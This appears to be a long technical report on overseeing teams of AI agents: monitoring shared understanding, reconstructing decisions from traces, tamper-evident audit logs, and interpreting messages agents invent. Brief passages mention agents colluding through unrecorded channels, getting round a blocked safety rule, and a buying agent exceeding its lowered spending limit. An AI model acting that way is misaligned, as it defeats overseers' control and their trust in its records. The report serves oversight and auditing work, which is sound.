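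The jump from 4% to 84% is strong evidence for studying the agents together, but the method depends on conditions that many current systems do not meet. It assumes that agents tell the truth and follow a plan the monitor already has, whereas language-model agents often make up their plans as they go. Predictions about messages were less useful in two runs where more agents crashed or stopped responding. The program's main estimate also assumed that teammates were carrying out the same joint plan, and the program needed separate checks to detect when they were not, which is what an overseer would want to find out in the purchasing example. The method suits a pipeline with fixed stages much better than a group of agents that divide up the work among themselves.

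### How far the human evidence applies to AI agents

People usually have to train together to develop shared mental models, but copies of one language model start with much the same habits and assumptions. They also tend to make the same errors, as debating agents do. A high similarity score between two copies is therefore almost no evidence that they are right, so an overseer should compare their answers with the company's rules.

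A remedy that works for one model may fail for another. Li and colleagues told one agent in a group of four to argue against the others. This raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2%, but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. A company adding a designated critic should test the critic on the models it uses, and test again when it replaces them.

Agents can exchange far more information than people can. No committee could begin by reciting everything its members know, but agents did something close to this in Li's disclosure test. An overseer can also keep an exact list of what each agent has received, whereas psychologists often have to ask people what they think their teammates know. Full disclosure worked so well partly because each task contained only a few facts. In a real job, nobody may know in advance which of thousands of documents matter. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues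 (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, cite a study in which files that gave agents extra context raised costs and did not generally improve their success.

Agents may also lack the common sense that makes people stop and ask. An experienced purchasing clerk who received Finder's note might well reply, "Did you look this up or just find a copy?" Lindley and colleagues cite research in which language models produced fewer of the clarifications and acknowledgements that people use to establish that they understand each other, and seemed to proceed as if that understanding already existed. A handoff without questions is therefore much weaker evidence of understanding among agents than among people.

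For these reasons, an overseer should not expect the correlations from human teams to hold for agents. The test methods are more useful. Researchers have already run hidden-profile tests on language models, so those results don't have to be extrapolated from people. The drone-crew results still do, and human crews build up a routine over several missions, while agents may start each job with no memory of the last one. A company would have to find out for itself how its agents respond to a disruption.

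### Signals worth watching

For each important decision, the overseer can list which agents held relevant information and check whether it reached the deciding agent in time. Counting messages is a poor substitute, because agents can exchange many messages without passing on anything new. Quiet agents deserve attention if they have their own source of information. Babu and colleagues built a program that steers a discussion by choosing which agent speaks next and what to ask it for. Removing the program's option to ask a quiet agent for its facts hurt accuracy more than removing any other option.

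**Unshared facts.** Software can compare what each agent received with what it passed on, and list the facts that stayed with one agent. It can also detect when agents may be agreeing too soon. Babu's program raised a warning if, early in the discussion, the agents' average confidence in the leading answer exceeded 70% while the latest message added little new evidence. Using simple rules based on signals like this, the program raised average accuracy across 12 models to 83%, compared with 26% when agents took turns. It also tested alternative next moves before choosing one, which could be too slow or expensive in a live system. A language model helped judge which messages were repetitive, so someone should check a sample of those judgements.

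**Unstated assumptions.** People's actions can reveal an assumption that they never mention. Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard (2021), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs*, had teams of three search a simulated building for victims and leave numbered markers by the rooms. Without telling the players, they gave one member of each team a key in which the meanings of two markers were swapped. A program identified the player with that key from what the players saw and which markers they placed. It did significantly better than chance and about as well as human observers, but it had the advantage of starting with both keys and the information that exactly one player had the different one.

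The purchasing company could do something similar with the word "verified". One agent might use it to mean that somebody has seen a licence, and another to mean that somebody has looked up the licence in the register. An overseer can compare each agent's use of the word with the information that agent had at the time.

**Recovery after disruption.** In a test environment, the company can take the register offline or remove the expiry date from Finder's note. The overseer then watches whether Checker asks for the missing information, holds the order or approves it anyway, and whether Buyer waits. Speed alone is a misleading measure of recovery, because an agent that guesses the missing information will resume work fastest.

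## Recording the interactions so that a decision can be reconstructed

Most of these checks depend on knowing what each agent had received by the time it decided. A company that keeps a separate log for each agent may be unable to work this out, even if every log is complete.

### Why separate logs do not fit together

Suppose Checker's clock is running a minute slow. Finder's log shows that it sent its note about a supplier at 10:04:10, and Checker's log shows an approval at 10:03:50, so Checker appears to have approved the supplier before hearing from Finder. Even with accurate clocks, if Finder sent notes about three suppliers that morning and Checker's log contains only "input received", the logs don't show which note led to which approval. And if Finder left the note in a shared folder, the handoff may be missing from both logs, because neither agent sent or received a message.

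*Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a real system with this weakness. The system's five agents help staff monitor a company's computers, and each agent writes its own log of model calls and tool calls. Engineers can use a log to see how long an agent took or which tool call produced a wrong answer. But to follow one request through the system, they have to join the logs of all the agents it reached.

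### Identifiers for jobs, steps and agents

Engineers already use distributed tracing to follow a request across many computers. The first program to handle the request creates a trace identifier, and every later program copies it. Each timed step, called a span, has its own identifier and records the identifier of its parent, the step that triggered it. The W3C Trace Context web standard defines how programs pass these identifiers to each other.

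Agents can include the identifiers in their messages. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that attaches them when one agent sends a message and reads them when another receives it, so the record links the two events. An overseer could then match Finder's note with Checker's approval even if the clocks disagree.

Reid and colleagues recommend giving each running copy of an agent its own identifier, because a log entry labeled only "Checker" doesn't show which copy acted if four were running. They also recommend linking each identifier to a named person who is accountable for the agent. If several agents share a login, the log may show which login was used to place an order, but not which agent placed it or who authorized it.

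A shared identifier shows only that software labelled two records as part of the same job. The connection is lost if one program fails to copy the label, or if the work is saved to a file and resumed in a later session. *AgentLoupe* (2026) addresses this by attaching labels inside the operating system. When an agent writes a file, the file receives the label of the model exchange that led to it, and keeps that label when another program opens it. In the AI Village, an overseer could have used such labels to trace the agents' search for the contact list back to the moment when Claude Sonnet created the empty file. The method requires control of the computers involved, and a company won't control its suppliers' machines.

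### Ordering events without trusting the clocks

In 1978 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport defined an order of events that doesn't depend on clocks. Event *a* happened before event *b* if one agent did both and did *a* first, if *a* is the sending of a message and *b* is its receipt, or if a chain of such steps leads from *a* to *b*. If no chain connects two events in either direction, they are concurrent, and neither can have influenced the other through the recorded channels.

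Lamport also gave a simple way to number events consistently with this order. Each agent keeps a counter and adds one for every event. It attaches the current number to each message it sends. An agent that receives a message sets its counter to one more than the larger of its own number and the message's. In the purchasing example:

| Event | Number |
|---|---|
| Finder retrieves the copy of the licence | 1 |
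| Finder sends its note | 2 |
| Checker starts up | 1 |
| Checker receives the note | max(1, 2) + 1 = 3 |
| Checker sends its approval | 4 |
| Buyer receives the approval | 5 |
| Buyer places the order | 6 |

If *a* happened before *b*, then *a* always has the lower number:

$$a\rightarrow b \;\Longrightarrow\; C(a)<C(b)$$

An event with a lower number did not necessarily happen before one with a higher number. Checker's start has number 1 and Finder's sending of the note has number 2, but neither happened before the other. To tell whether one event happened before another, an overseer has to keep the links between events as well as the numbers, or use a longer label with a separate counter for each agent.

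This order is most useful for ruling things out. If the record covers every channel and no chain leads from a reply by the licence register to Checker's approval, Checker did not rely on such a reply. A chain shows only that one event could have influenced another. Finder's note reached Checker before the approval, for example, but Checker might have approved the supplier anyway. The company should also keep ordinary timestamps, since a licence expires on a calendar date.

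### Recording what each item was made from

Provenance records link each item to the earlier items and actions it came from, so an overseer can see what Checker used to produce its approval, not just that the note came first. PROV, a web standard from 2013, provides general terms for such records, including entities (such as documents), activities and agents. Working backwards from Buyer's order, the overseer would find Checker's approval, then Finder's note, then the copy of the licence, but not the register.

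An item can influence a decision without giving good grounds for it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, therefore uses two views of a run. One shows everything that happened and what depended on what, and the other shows only which evidence supports or contradicts which claim. If a claim drew on a document but nobody recorded whether the document supports the claim, the survey marks the link as only a candidate. Finder's note, for example, clearly contributed to the approval, but it does not support the claim that the licence was valid.

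The survey also distinguishes what a link asserts from how it was produced, which matters when agents report their own sources. If the software around Checker records which documents Checker loaded, an overseer can give that record more weight than a list of sources Checker writes afterwards.

Even a perfect record of events does not show why they happened. The record might show that Checker had its instructions, Finder's note and the supplier's address when it approved the supplier, but not whether the note's confident wording led to the approval. Reid and colleagues suggest also logging what each agent inferred from what it received. That would help an overseer find where a misunderstanding started, although an agent's account of its inferences may not match its actual reasoning. To test the account, the company would have to rerun Checker with a different note.

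### Keeping the versions

A rerun is informative only if it uses the same agent, so the company needs to keep the exact model, instructions, tools and settings that Checker had on the day. The model's name alone may not be enough to identify it. OpenTelemetry, an open project that sets widely used conventions for software monitoring, has separate fields for the model a program requested and the model that responded. The examples in its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* show a request for "gpt-4" answered by "gpt-4-0613".

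Some systems save a hash of the instructions instead of the full text. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. An overseer can use it to confirm that a stored copy of Checker's instructions is the one Checker used, but not to recover instructions that the company has deleted.

The record should also track versions of an agent's memory. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out that an out-of-date memory at step 3 may not cause a visible failure until step 18, and that ordinary spans do not record how fresh a memory was. If Finder reuses saved licence details, the record should include when it saved them.

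Even with all this in place, a rerun may not repeat the original decision. A language model's output is partly random, and OpenTelemetry describes a fixed random seed only as making the same result more likely. Several reruns can show how often Checker makes the same mistake under the same conditions, but they can't prove what caused the original one.

### Making changes to the record detectable

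The company could still alter the log after an unlawful purchase came to light. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, rank protection against this on four levels. At the bottom, anyone with access can change an entry without detection. An append-only log prevents deletion and reordering. A hash chain goes further by including each entry's predecessor in its fingerprint, where *e* is an entry and *H* is the hash function:

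$$h_i = H(e_i,\,h_{i-1})$$

If somebody edits an entry, its hash and every later hash no longer match. But a person who controls the whole log can edit the entry and recalculate those hashes. At the top level, the recorder therefore adds digital signatures, which outsiders can check without relying on the company's system. Whoever holds the signing key could still sign a rewritten log. Sending each new hash to an independent party makes such a rewrite detectable, because the rewritten log would not match the hashes that party already holds.

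None of these measures establishes that an entry was true or complete when the recorder wrote it. Kühlewind and Birkholz, in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026), distinguish two kinds of assurance. Attestation gives evidence of which software produced a record and how that software was configured. Registration in a public or independently run log shows that the record existed in that form at a certain time. A company could have both for the record of Checker's approval and still not know whether Checker looked at the register.

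### iCORE: tying finished work to evidence

The methods so far record what agents did. They do not keep track of what remained to be done, so the missing register query leaves no entry. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling*, propose a record that does. They call it iCORE, and it has three parts:

$$X=(G,\,Q,\,\Pi)$$

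The graph *G* records what happened. Its nodes are actions and artefacts, such as messages, plans and tool results, and its edges show which action produced, used, passed on or checked which artefact. Every edge runs forward in logical time, as in Lamport's scheme.

*Q* is a graph of the work. Each point is an obligation, meaning a piece of work that somebody must deal with, and the graph shows who holds it and what it depends on. New obligations can appear while the agents are working. Each has one of eight statuses:

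- open: identified, but the agent cannot start yet;
- ready: the agent can start;
- blocked: waiting for a recorded condition;
- closed: carried out;
- submitted: waiting for validation or for combination with other work;
- accepted: validated;
- rejected: failed validation;
- invalid: unusable under the rules.

The audit map, Π, connects the two graphs. It shows which obligations each action affected and how, for example by assigning or verifying them. It also holds a certificate for each change, containing the claim, the evidence for it and the issuer. A certificate counts only if it is current, the issuer had authority to make that claim, and the evidence meets validation rules that the system's owner set before the run.

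### Work soundness

A state is work-sound if every claim about the work that could still affect a decision has a finite chain of valid evidence leading back to recorded actions or initial inputs. Zhang and colleagues also give a score for states that fall short. Each obligation *q* has a weight *w*, and *J* is 1 if all the relevant claims about that obligation have support and 0 otherwise:

$$\mathrm{snd}(X)=\frac{\sum_q w_q\,J(q)}{\sum_q w_q}$$

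Software can enforce soundness one update at a time. If the first state is sound and the software accepts only updates with valid evidence, every later state is also sound. This follows from the definitions, but it is useful because the checker never has to re-examine the whole history.

In the purchasing example, suppose the company's rules say that only a reply from the official register can support "licence verified". The company gives three obligations equal weight:

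| Recorded action | Claim about the work | Evidence given | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finder sends its note | Proposed a supplier | The copy of the licence and the note | Yes |
| Checker approves the supplier | Licence verified | Finder's note | No, because *G* contains no reply from the register |
| Buyer places the order | Ordered from a verified supplier | The order confirmation and Checker's approval | No, because the approval has no valid support |

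If an observer only wrote down the agents' claims, the soundness score would be 1/3. If the company enforced the rules, the software would record that Checker approved but would not mark the licence as verified. The obligation would remain unresolved and assigned to Checker, so the record would show that the check was missing.

iCORE would not necessarily have stopped the purchase. The existing system keeps control of what the agents do, so Buyer could still place the order unless the company made it wait for an accepted verification. The result also depends on the company's rules. Had they allowed a note from Finder as evidence, the same record would have been perfectly sound and the supplier still unlicensed. Finally, iCORE shows that Checker's claim lacked support but not why Checker failed to query the register.

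### What the iCORE experiments found

Zhang and colleagues also check whether the right agent holds each obligation. Before the run, the owner defines how to estimate each agent's value for a piece of work, on a scale from 0 to 1. An assignment is stable if no available agent would be better by more than a small margin, ε. State quality is the average of the soundness score and the share of work with a stable assignment. If performance is the sum of separate pieces of work, the validation rules catch every relevant fault and the value estimates are not too high, quality sets a minimum for expected performance:

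$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Perf}\mid X]\;\ge\;2\,(p_{\min}-\varepsilon)\,\max\!\left(\mathrm{cq}(X)-\tfrac12,\;0\right)$$

Here cq is the state quality, and every piece of work must have an available agent with a value of at least *p*<sub>min</sub>. The experiments used 0.65 for *p*<sub>min</sub> and 0.05 for ε, so a state with quality 0.85 guarantees expected performance of at least 0.42. There is no performance guarantee for a state with quality 0.5 or less.

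The researchers tested an active version called iCORE-Audit. It sends a diagnosis to the agent responsible for the repair when a claim lacks evidence, when another agent would clearly do the work better, or when the work stalls. In the purchasing case, it could notify Checker that the register's reply was missing. It locks the list of affected obligations before asking for a repair, so an agent cannot improve the score by deleting a difficult obligation.

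The tests used six kinds of structured task, with three agents on each. One set of 540 runs used controlled agents with planted faults such as missing evidence or poor assignments. A further 108 runs covered three of the tasks with a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Four baselines gave the agents less information: nothing from a monitor, only *G*, only *Q*, or the trace with a language-model judge. In a fifth condition, a monitor observed the full iCORE state but gave no feedback. All scores are out of 100:

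| | Quality, controlled agents | Final performance, controlled agents | Quality, language model | Final performance, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the four partial baselines | 73.8 | 67.1 | 68.3 | 49.5 |
| Full state, observation only | 68.4 | 63.8 | 58.6 | 35.6 |
| iCORE-Audit | 79.9 | 78.9 | 85.0 | 66.7 |

Compared with observation alone, iCORE-Audit raised quality over the whole run by 11.5 points with controlled agents and 26.4 with the language model. Final performance rose by 15.1 and 31.0 points, respectively. Zhang and colleagues emphasise these gains, but observation alone scored below the best partial baseline in every column. Against that baseline, final performance rose by about 12 and 17 points. This comparison is somewhat harsh on iCORE-Audit because the best baseline can differ from column to column, but it suggests that the agents benefited from the feedback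 and not from the existence of a fuller record.

Final performance is better evidence than quality, because quality is iCORE's own measure and the software accepts a repair only if quality does not fall on the affected work. The language model was tiny by current standards and chose from a limited set of options, so the results don't show how well the method works when capable agents plan freely and somebody has to translate their prose into claims about obligations.

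Zhang and colleagues assume that agents are fully cooperative and not strategic. An agent that wanted to deceive the company might produce whatever artefact the rules accept, or coordinate through a channel that *G* does not include. iCORE would not flag the two agents that always choose the same side, because neither makes an unsupported claim about its work. The method is better suited to a purchasing team that makes honest mistakes than to a group of agents that may be colluding.

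### What an audit needs, and what it can recover without logs

*Auditable Agents* sets out a broader test for records. For an action that matters, an auditor must be able to establish what happened, the context, whether it broke a rule, who was responsible and whether the evidence is trustworthy. Nian and colleagues argue that each of these can fail separately. For example, a log might show that an agent sent an email after a person approved it, but omit that a safety rule had blocked an earlier version. The auditor then could not tell whether the email was ordinary or a successful attempt to get around the rule.

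The auditor can conclude that the agent complied with a rule, that it broke the rule, or that the record is insufficient to tell. One missing field is enough to make the record insufficient. If the purchasing company logs each query to the register but not the supplier's name, the auditor can't tell whether Checker looked up this supplier, however many queries are logged.

Even if the logs are lost, an auditor may be able to work out which agent wrote which part of a text. Nian and colleagues describe a method called implicit execution tracing, which slightly shifts each agent's choice of words in a statistical pattern tied to a secret key. The auditor, if given the keys, can look for these patterns in the finished text.

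In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent, and the passages it marked out overlapped with the true ones by 81% to 84%. When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, attribution accuracy was only 21.5% to 24.5%, compared with 0% to 4.2% for the baselines. Picking an agent at random would be right 17% to 25% of the time. The baselines scored well below that, which suggests that the measure is stricter than picking the right agent, but the method's score is too low to settle a dispute over who wrote something.

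The company must also set up the keys before the agents write anything. The method recovers the order of passages in the final text, but not who sent messages to whom. In the purchasing case, it might show that Finder wrote the sentence about the licence, but not whether Checker queried the register.

### When no single party holds the whole record

In the example so far, the company controls all three agents. If the expired licence came from a supplier's sales agent, the record of that handoff would be split between the two firms. Reid and colleagues call this a broken attribution chain, in which each organisation may have excellent logs but nobody can combine them.

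For organisations that operate under agreed rules, they recommend a shared identity system that lets everyone check which organisation an agent belongs to. Each participant then signs the record of its own agents' actions, and these records form a joint log that nobody can alter unnoticed. A signature commits the signer to one account, though it does not prove that an action took place. If the supplier's signed record includes the licence's expiry date and the company's signed record of the same message does not, investigators know which handoff to examine.

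Kühlewind and Birkholz work out such a scheme in more detail. In their example, a user asks for a cheap flight, and the request passes from the user's agent to a booking agency's agent and then to an airline's. The user gets a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled, and has no way to show which agent was at fault. Under their proposal, the user's system records the original request, each agent records what it did and delegated, and the airline's service records the request as it arrived. The service's record is valuable because it does not rely on an agent's description of its own behaviour.

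The scheme also records changes in permission. Reid and colleagues describe a buying agent with a limit of $20,000 that negotiates for several days. The buyer lowers the limit to $10,000 partway through, but the agent checked its authority only at the start and closes a deal above the new limit. An ordinary log would show the completed purchase, but it would take a dated record of the permission change to show that the agent no longer had authority to make it.

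Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design fails if a service refuses to record what happened, or if all the parties collude. The first case matters in a dispute, because a supplier at fault has a motive not to keep a record. A contract could require the record and treat its absence as a breach, but that would not recover the missing facts.

Reid and colleagues note that no authority on the open internet can make every operator identify its agents, and that an agent that cheats can return under another name. In that setting, the company can reliably record only what enters or leaves its own systems, so it has good reason to require a person's approval before an agent makes an expensive commitment to an unknown party.

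### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

Recording actions as they happen doesn't have to slow agents down much. Nian and colleagues cite tests of Aegis, software that checks each tool call against a policy before the call runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and less than about 23 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Aegis wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, so a busy company would have to pay people to review false alarms. Its records identified the agent that made a call but not the full chain of delegation behind it.

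Privacy is harder to protect, because an auditor needs the content of messages to see what Checker knew, and those messages can contain personal data, prices or confidential plans. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest placing only a hash in the shared log and keeping the text elsewhere under tighter control. The owner could then delete the text when the law or a contract requires it without breaking the log, but auditors could no longer reconstruct that part of the decision. A hash alone does little to hide something short and predictable, such as a price, because an outsider can hash every likely price until one matches.

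Identifiers can reveal business secrets even if nobody reads the messages. As Kühlewind and Birkholz explain, a trace identifier that travels between organisations reveals that a job exists and roughly how large it is. The delegation chain sent with it can expose who took part earlier in the job, and the links to parent steps can expose how the work was organised. A supplier might learn which other firms the company had approached. The company can replace the delegation chain with a meaningless code whenever a request leaves its systems. An auditor would then need the company's help to decode it, so the parties should agree in advance when the company must provide that help.

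### What the current tracing standards leave out

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are the closest thing to a common format for agent traces. According to *The Two-Ledger Model* (November 2026), a paper on tracking the cost of agents, the conventions now cover agents, workflows and the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools. Their official status is still "Development", meaning they are not yet stable.

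In April 2026, the agent conventions listed eight operations, including calling an agent, running a tool and retrieving data, but none specifically for handing responsibility from one agent to another. Recording of messages and instructions was off by default. That is sensible for privacy, but a company that leaves the default unchanged could have a complete set of spans for the purchase and no copy of Finder's note.

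Ordinary spans also record little about authority. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) points out that a span for an API call, in which one program calls another, need not identify the human goal, the policy decision or the authority behind it. It also cites work showing that different allocations of authority can leave identical logs. If Finder and Checker can both approve suppliers, the spans might look the same whichever one the company made responsible.

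Zhu and Pu (2026) measured how much such omissions matter in *TelemetrySuffBench*. They planted errors in simulated agent workflows, such as an early reference to the wrong document that took effect only several steps later. Five language models examined different versions of the same traces. When the traces contained only the fields that map directly onto OpenTelemetry's general conventions, the models detected almost every failure but found the step where it began at most 0.5% of the time. Fuller traces made diagnosis far easier for some models. Zhu and Pu chose the standard fields conservatively, so a company that turns on recording of message content would probably do better.

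Several drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, are intended to fill the gaps. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a format for recording agents' conversations. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes hash-chained logs with optional signatures, partly to meet the EU AI Act's logging requirements. Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture would add records of delegations and changes in permission to those of conversations and actions, but none of its four record types links a claim such as "licence verified" to the evidence for it. For now, a company that wants that link has to build it into its own records. All three proposals may change or lapse.

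## Testing what the agents' messages mean and whether they matter

An overseer with a complete record of messages can still misread one, or read it correctly and wrongly assume that it affected the agent that received it. Researchers met both problems when studying emergent communication, in which agents develop their own signalling system during training because it helps them succeed, without anyone assigning meanings to the signals.

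### Messages that no agent used

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, trained pairs of small neural networks to play simple games. In each round, both agents saw the payoffs each would get from every combination of actions. They exchanged symbols from a small set, then acted at the same time. When the payoffs stayed the same, the agents didn't learn to communicate. When the payoffs changed at random every round, an agent's message began to predict its next action.

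The agents' messages predicted their senders' actions, but this doesn't show that the agents were announcing their plans. When the researchers trained new agents and replaced every message with a random one before it arrived, the original messages still predicted their senders' actions about as well, although no other agent ever received them.

The researchers measured the link with speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message *m* and its own next action *a*:

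$$SC=\sum_{a,m}p(a,m)\,\log\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}$$

The probabilities are frequencies over many rounds. The score is 0 if the message and the action are unrelated, and it rises as the message predicts the action better.

| How the researchers trained the agents | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| With scrambled messages | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
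| Without training the part that produces messages | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| With separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The last two rows point to the cause. Each agent normally used the same internal layers to choose its action and its message. Those layers learned to sort situations by the best action, and the messages came to reflect that sorting as a side effect. The messages were of little use to the listeners, who could already predict the other agent's action just as well from the payoffs.

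Lowe and colleagues distinguish positive signalling, where a message carries information about what its sender saw or will do, from positive listening, where a message changes what its receiver does. Their agents showed a good deal of positive signalling but almost no positive listening. They also reviewed the measures then in use and found that most captured only signalling.

### Measuring whether a message changes anything

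To measure listening, someone has to intervene. Lowe and colleagues' causal influence of communication (CIC) holds the listener's situation fixed, substitutes each possible message in turn and compares the listener's action probabilities. In the formula, *T* is the number of test situations, *o<sub>t</sub>* is what the listener observes in situation *t*, π is the listener's policy and *p<sub>t</sub>*(*m*) is the probability of each message:

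$$CIC=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{a,m}p_t(m)\,\pi(a\mid o_t,m)\,\log_2\frac{\pi(a\mid o_t,m)}{\sum_{m'}p_t(m')\,\pi(a\mid o_t,m')}$$

Suppose an experimenter sets a message to 0 or 1 by flipping a coin. The listener picks action A 90% of the time after a 1 and 10% of the time after a 0, so it picks A half the time overall. The influence is the same for both messages:

$$0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx 0.76-0.23=0.53\text{ bits}$$

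A listener that always followed the message would score 1 bit. One that picked A half the time regardless of the message would score 0, even if the sender's own action always matched its message.

In the purchasing example, a flag from Checker has no influence on whether Buyer places the order, however accurate the flag is.

Real influence may not show up in the correlations in an ordinary log. Suppose Checker normally approves half of the small orders and half of the large ones, but the word "urgent" makes it approve every small order and hold every large one. If small and large orders are equally common, Checker approves half of all orders with or without the word, so the word appears to have no effect. CIC would detect the effect because it compares messages within each situation before averaging.

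In Lowe's games, changing the message had almost no effect on the listener in 89% of test games with two actions, and in 98% or more of the larger games. The published scores start above zero. A message with no effect scores 1.386 in the two-action games, where the average was 1.408.

Some messages that agents invent do help them complete a task. In *Interpretation of Emergent Communication in Heterogeneous Collaborative Embodied Agents*, Patel, Wani and colleagues (2021) paired an agent that had a map with one that moved through simulated rooms looking for three coloured objects in order. With learned messages, the pair found 63% to 70% of the objects, depending on the message format. With random messages, it found 24% to 28%, about the same as the 26% the moving agent found alone.

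### Reading an invented code

An overseer who knows that a message matters still has to find out what it means. One method is to check what the messages correlate with. Patel and colleagues compared the moving agent's messages with the colour of the object it was looking for. The values differed by colour, and similar colours such as red and pink had similar values, which suggests that a message may mean "I am looking for the red one". The random-message test supports the claim that the messages as a whole were useful, but not this reading. A more direct test would be to replace the "red" value with the "yellow" one and see whether the partner guided the agent to the yellow object.

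Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, showed how wrong such a reading can be. They repeated an earlier experiment in which a sender and a receiver both see two pictures. The sender knows which one is the target and sends one symbol, and the receiver must then pick the target. The pictures showed 463 kinds of things, so a pair of agents that succeeded might seem to have invented words for them.

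The researchers then tested the trained agents on images of random noise. Agents trained on shared pictures still succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A second group had trained on a harder version of the task, which should have encouraged general concepts because the receiver saw different pictures of the same kinds of thing. This group succeeded on noise 87% of the time.

The two agents had learned to represent pictures similarly to each other, but not as people do. Bouchacourt and Baroni measured how similar each agent's internal representations of different pictures were. These similarities correlated at 0.98 between the two agents, but at only 0.33 between each agent and the image-recognition network that supplied their input. In the agents' representations, two photographs of avocados had become dissimilar, while a cabin in a field and a telephone had become nearly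 identical. When the researchers swapped which noise image was the target, the sender's most likely symbol changed in more than 99% of pairs. The symbols apparently described how one image differed from the other, rather than what was in it.

An overseer might label a symbol "avocado" because it often accompanies avocados, but that label may fit every example so far without helping to predict the next one. A better test includes cases where the label should not apply. If the agents use the symbol just as successfully when there is no avocado, the label is wrong.

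**Topographic similarity** looks for structure in a whole code. It is the correlation between how different two things are and how different the messages about them are. In this invented example, both codes give each object its own message:

| Object | Orderly code | Scrambled code |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 1-1 | 1-1 |
| Red square | 1-2 | 2-2 |
| Blue circle | 2-1 | 2-1 |
| Blue square | 2-2 | 1-2 |

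In the orderly code, the first symbol gives the colour and the second gives the shape, so the topographic similarity is 1. In the scrambled code, the similarity is −0.5, although a listener with the right table could still identify every object. Agents can therefore communicate successfully even when the score is low. Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026), in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, trained agents on photographs of people, animals and round objects. Listeners identified about 95% of the photographs correctly, although topographic similarity was close to zero.

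**Rule extraction** can produce more specific readings. ASRD, Vanderplaetse and colleagues' method, works in four steps:

1. Group the messages by a known property of the picture, such as whether both shapes in it are filled in.
2. Find the positions in the messages where the symbol is the same throughout a group.
3. Where several positions vary together, treat them as a combination.
4. Discard positions where the symbol never changes in any group.

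In one code for pictures of two shapes, seven of the ten positions in each message always held the same symbol. The other three all held the symbol 10 when both shapes were filled in but different from each other. ASRD found no pattern for where the shapes were relative to each other, which may help explain why listeners chose the right picture only about 24% of the time. An overseer can use this analysis to learn what the code seems to leave out as well as what it contains.

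ASRD can find only the properties that somebody has listed in advance. It also worked poorly on the photographs, where one agent used a whole eight-symbol combination for a single idea such as skateboarding. *From Signals to Structure* (2026) found that language-model agents usually settled on a similar kind of code, a lookup table with one complete message per object. Some senders later reassigned the same symbols to different objects, so an overseer's dictionary needs dated entries and regular checks.

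**Probes** are small models trained to recover a chosen fact from a message or from an agent's internal state. A successful probe shows that the fact is recoverable. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this does not establish that the agent uses the fact. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) draws the same distinction for agents that exchange internal states instead of text.

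### Translating a message by what it makes a listener believe

Ordinary machine translation learns from texts paired with their translations, which don't exist for a code that agents invented. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) proposed in *Translating Neuralese* that two messages mean the same thing if they lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation. Suppose an agent sends a certain signal only when its car is about to enter a junction, and people playing the same game say "going in" at that point. The signal then translates as "going in", even if agents and people have never communicated with each other.

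The belief that a message *z* should produce follows from Bayes' rule. Let *x<sub>a</sub>* be the speaker's situation and *x<sub>b</sub>* what the listener sees:

$$\beta(z,x_b)=p(x_a\mid z,x_b)=\frac{p(z\mid x_a)\,p(x_a,x_b)}{\sum_{x_a'}p(z\mid x_a')\,p(x_a',x_b)}$$

To translate *z*, the method chooses the human phrase *z′* that minimises the average difference between the two beliefs, over the situations in which the messages are likely to occur:

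$$q(z,z')=\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}\big(\beta(z,x_b)\,\|\,\beta(z',x_b)\big)\big]$$

*D<sub>KL</sub>*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 if two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ.

Andreas and colleagues considered matching messages by the listener's actions instead, but found that this could produce false translations. In their example, one language has a name for each of three shapes, while the other has only "few" and "many" for the number of sides. The listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the shape's size. The hexagon and the few-sided shape are large, and the other many-sided shape is small. Translating "hexagon" as "few" guarantees that the listener pulls the right lever, but gives it a false belief about the shape. An overseer needs the true description, "many", even though it is less useful for choosing a lever.

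Choosing a translation that gives the listener true beliefs need not reduce reward much. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the translation's divergence is at most *D*, a rational listener loses no more than √(2*D*) in expected reward. This bound applies to a simplified game with one message and one action.

The practical results depended on the task. The method beat both random translation and a conventional approach when agents described colours and birds. In a driving game, two cars that could not see each other had to cross without colliding. A simulated human listener given translations of an agent's messages chose the correct one of two possible situations 57% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing and 85% for agents that shared the code. An overseer could not rely on translations this inaccurate to reconstruct an accident.

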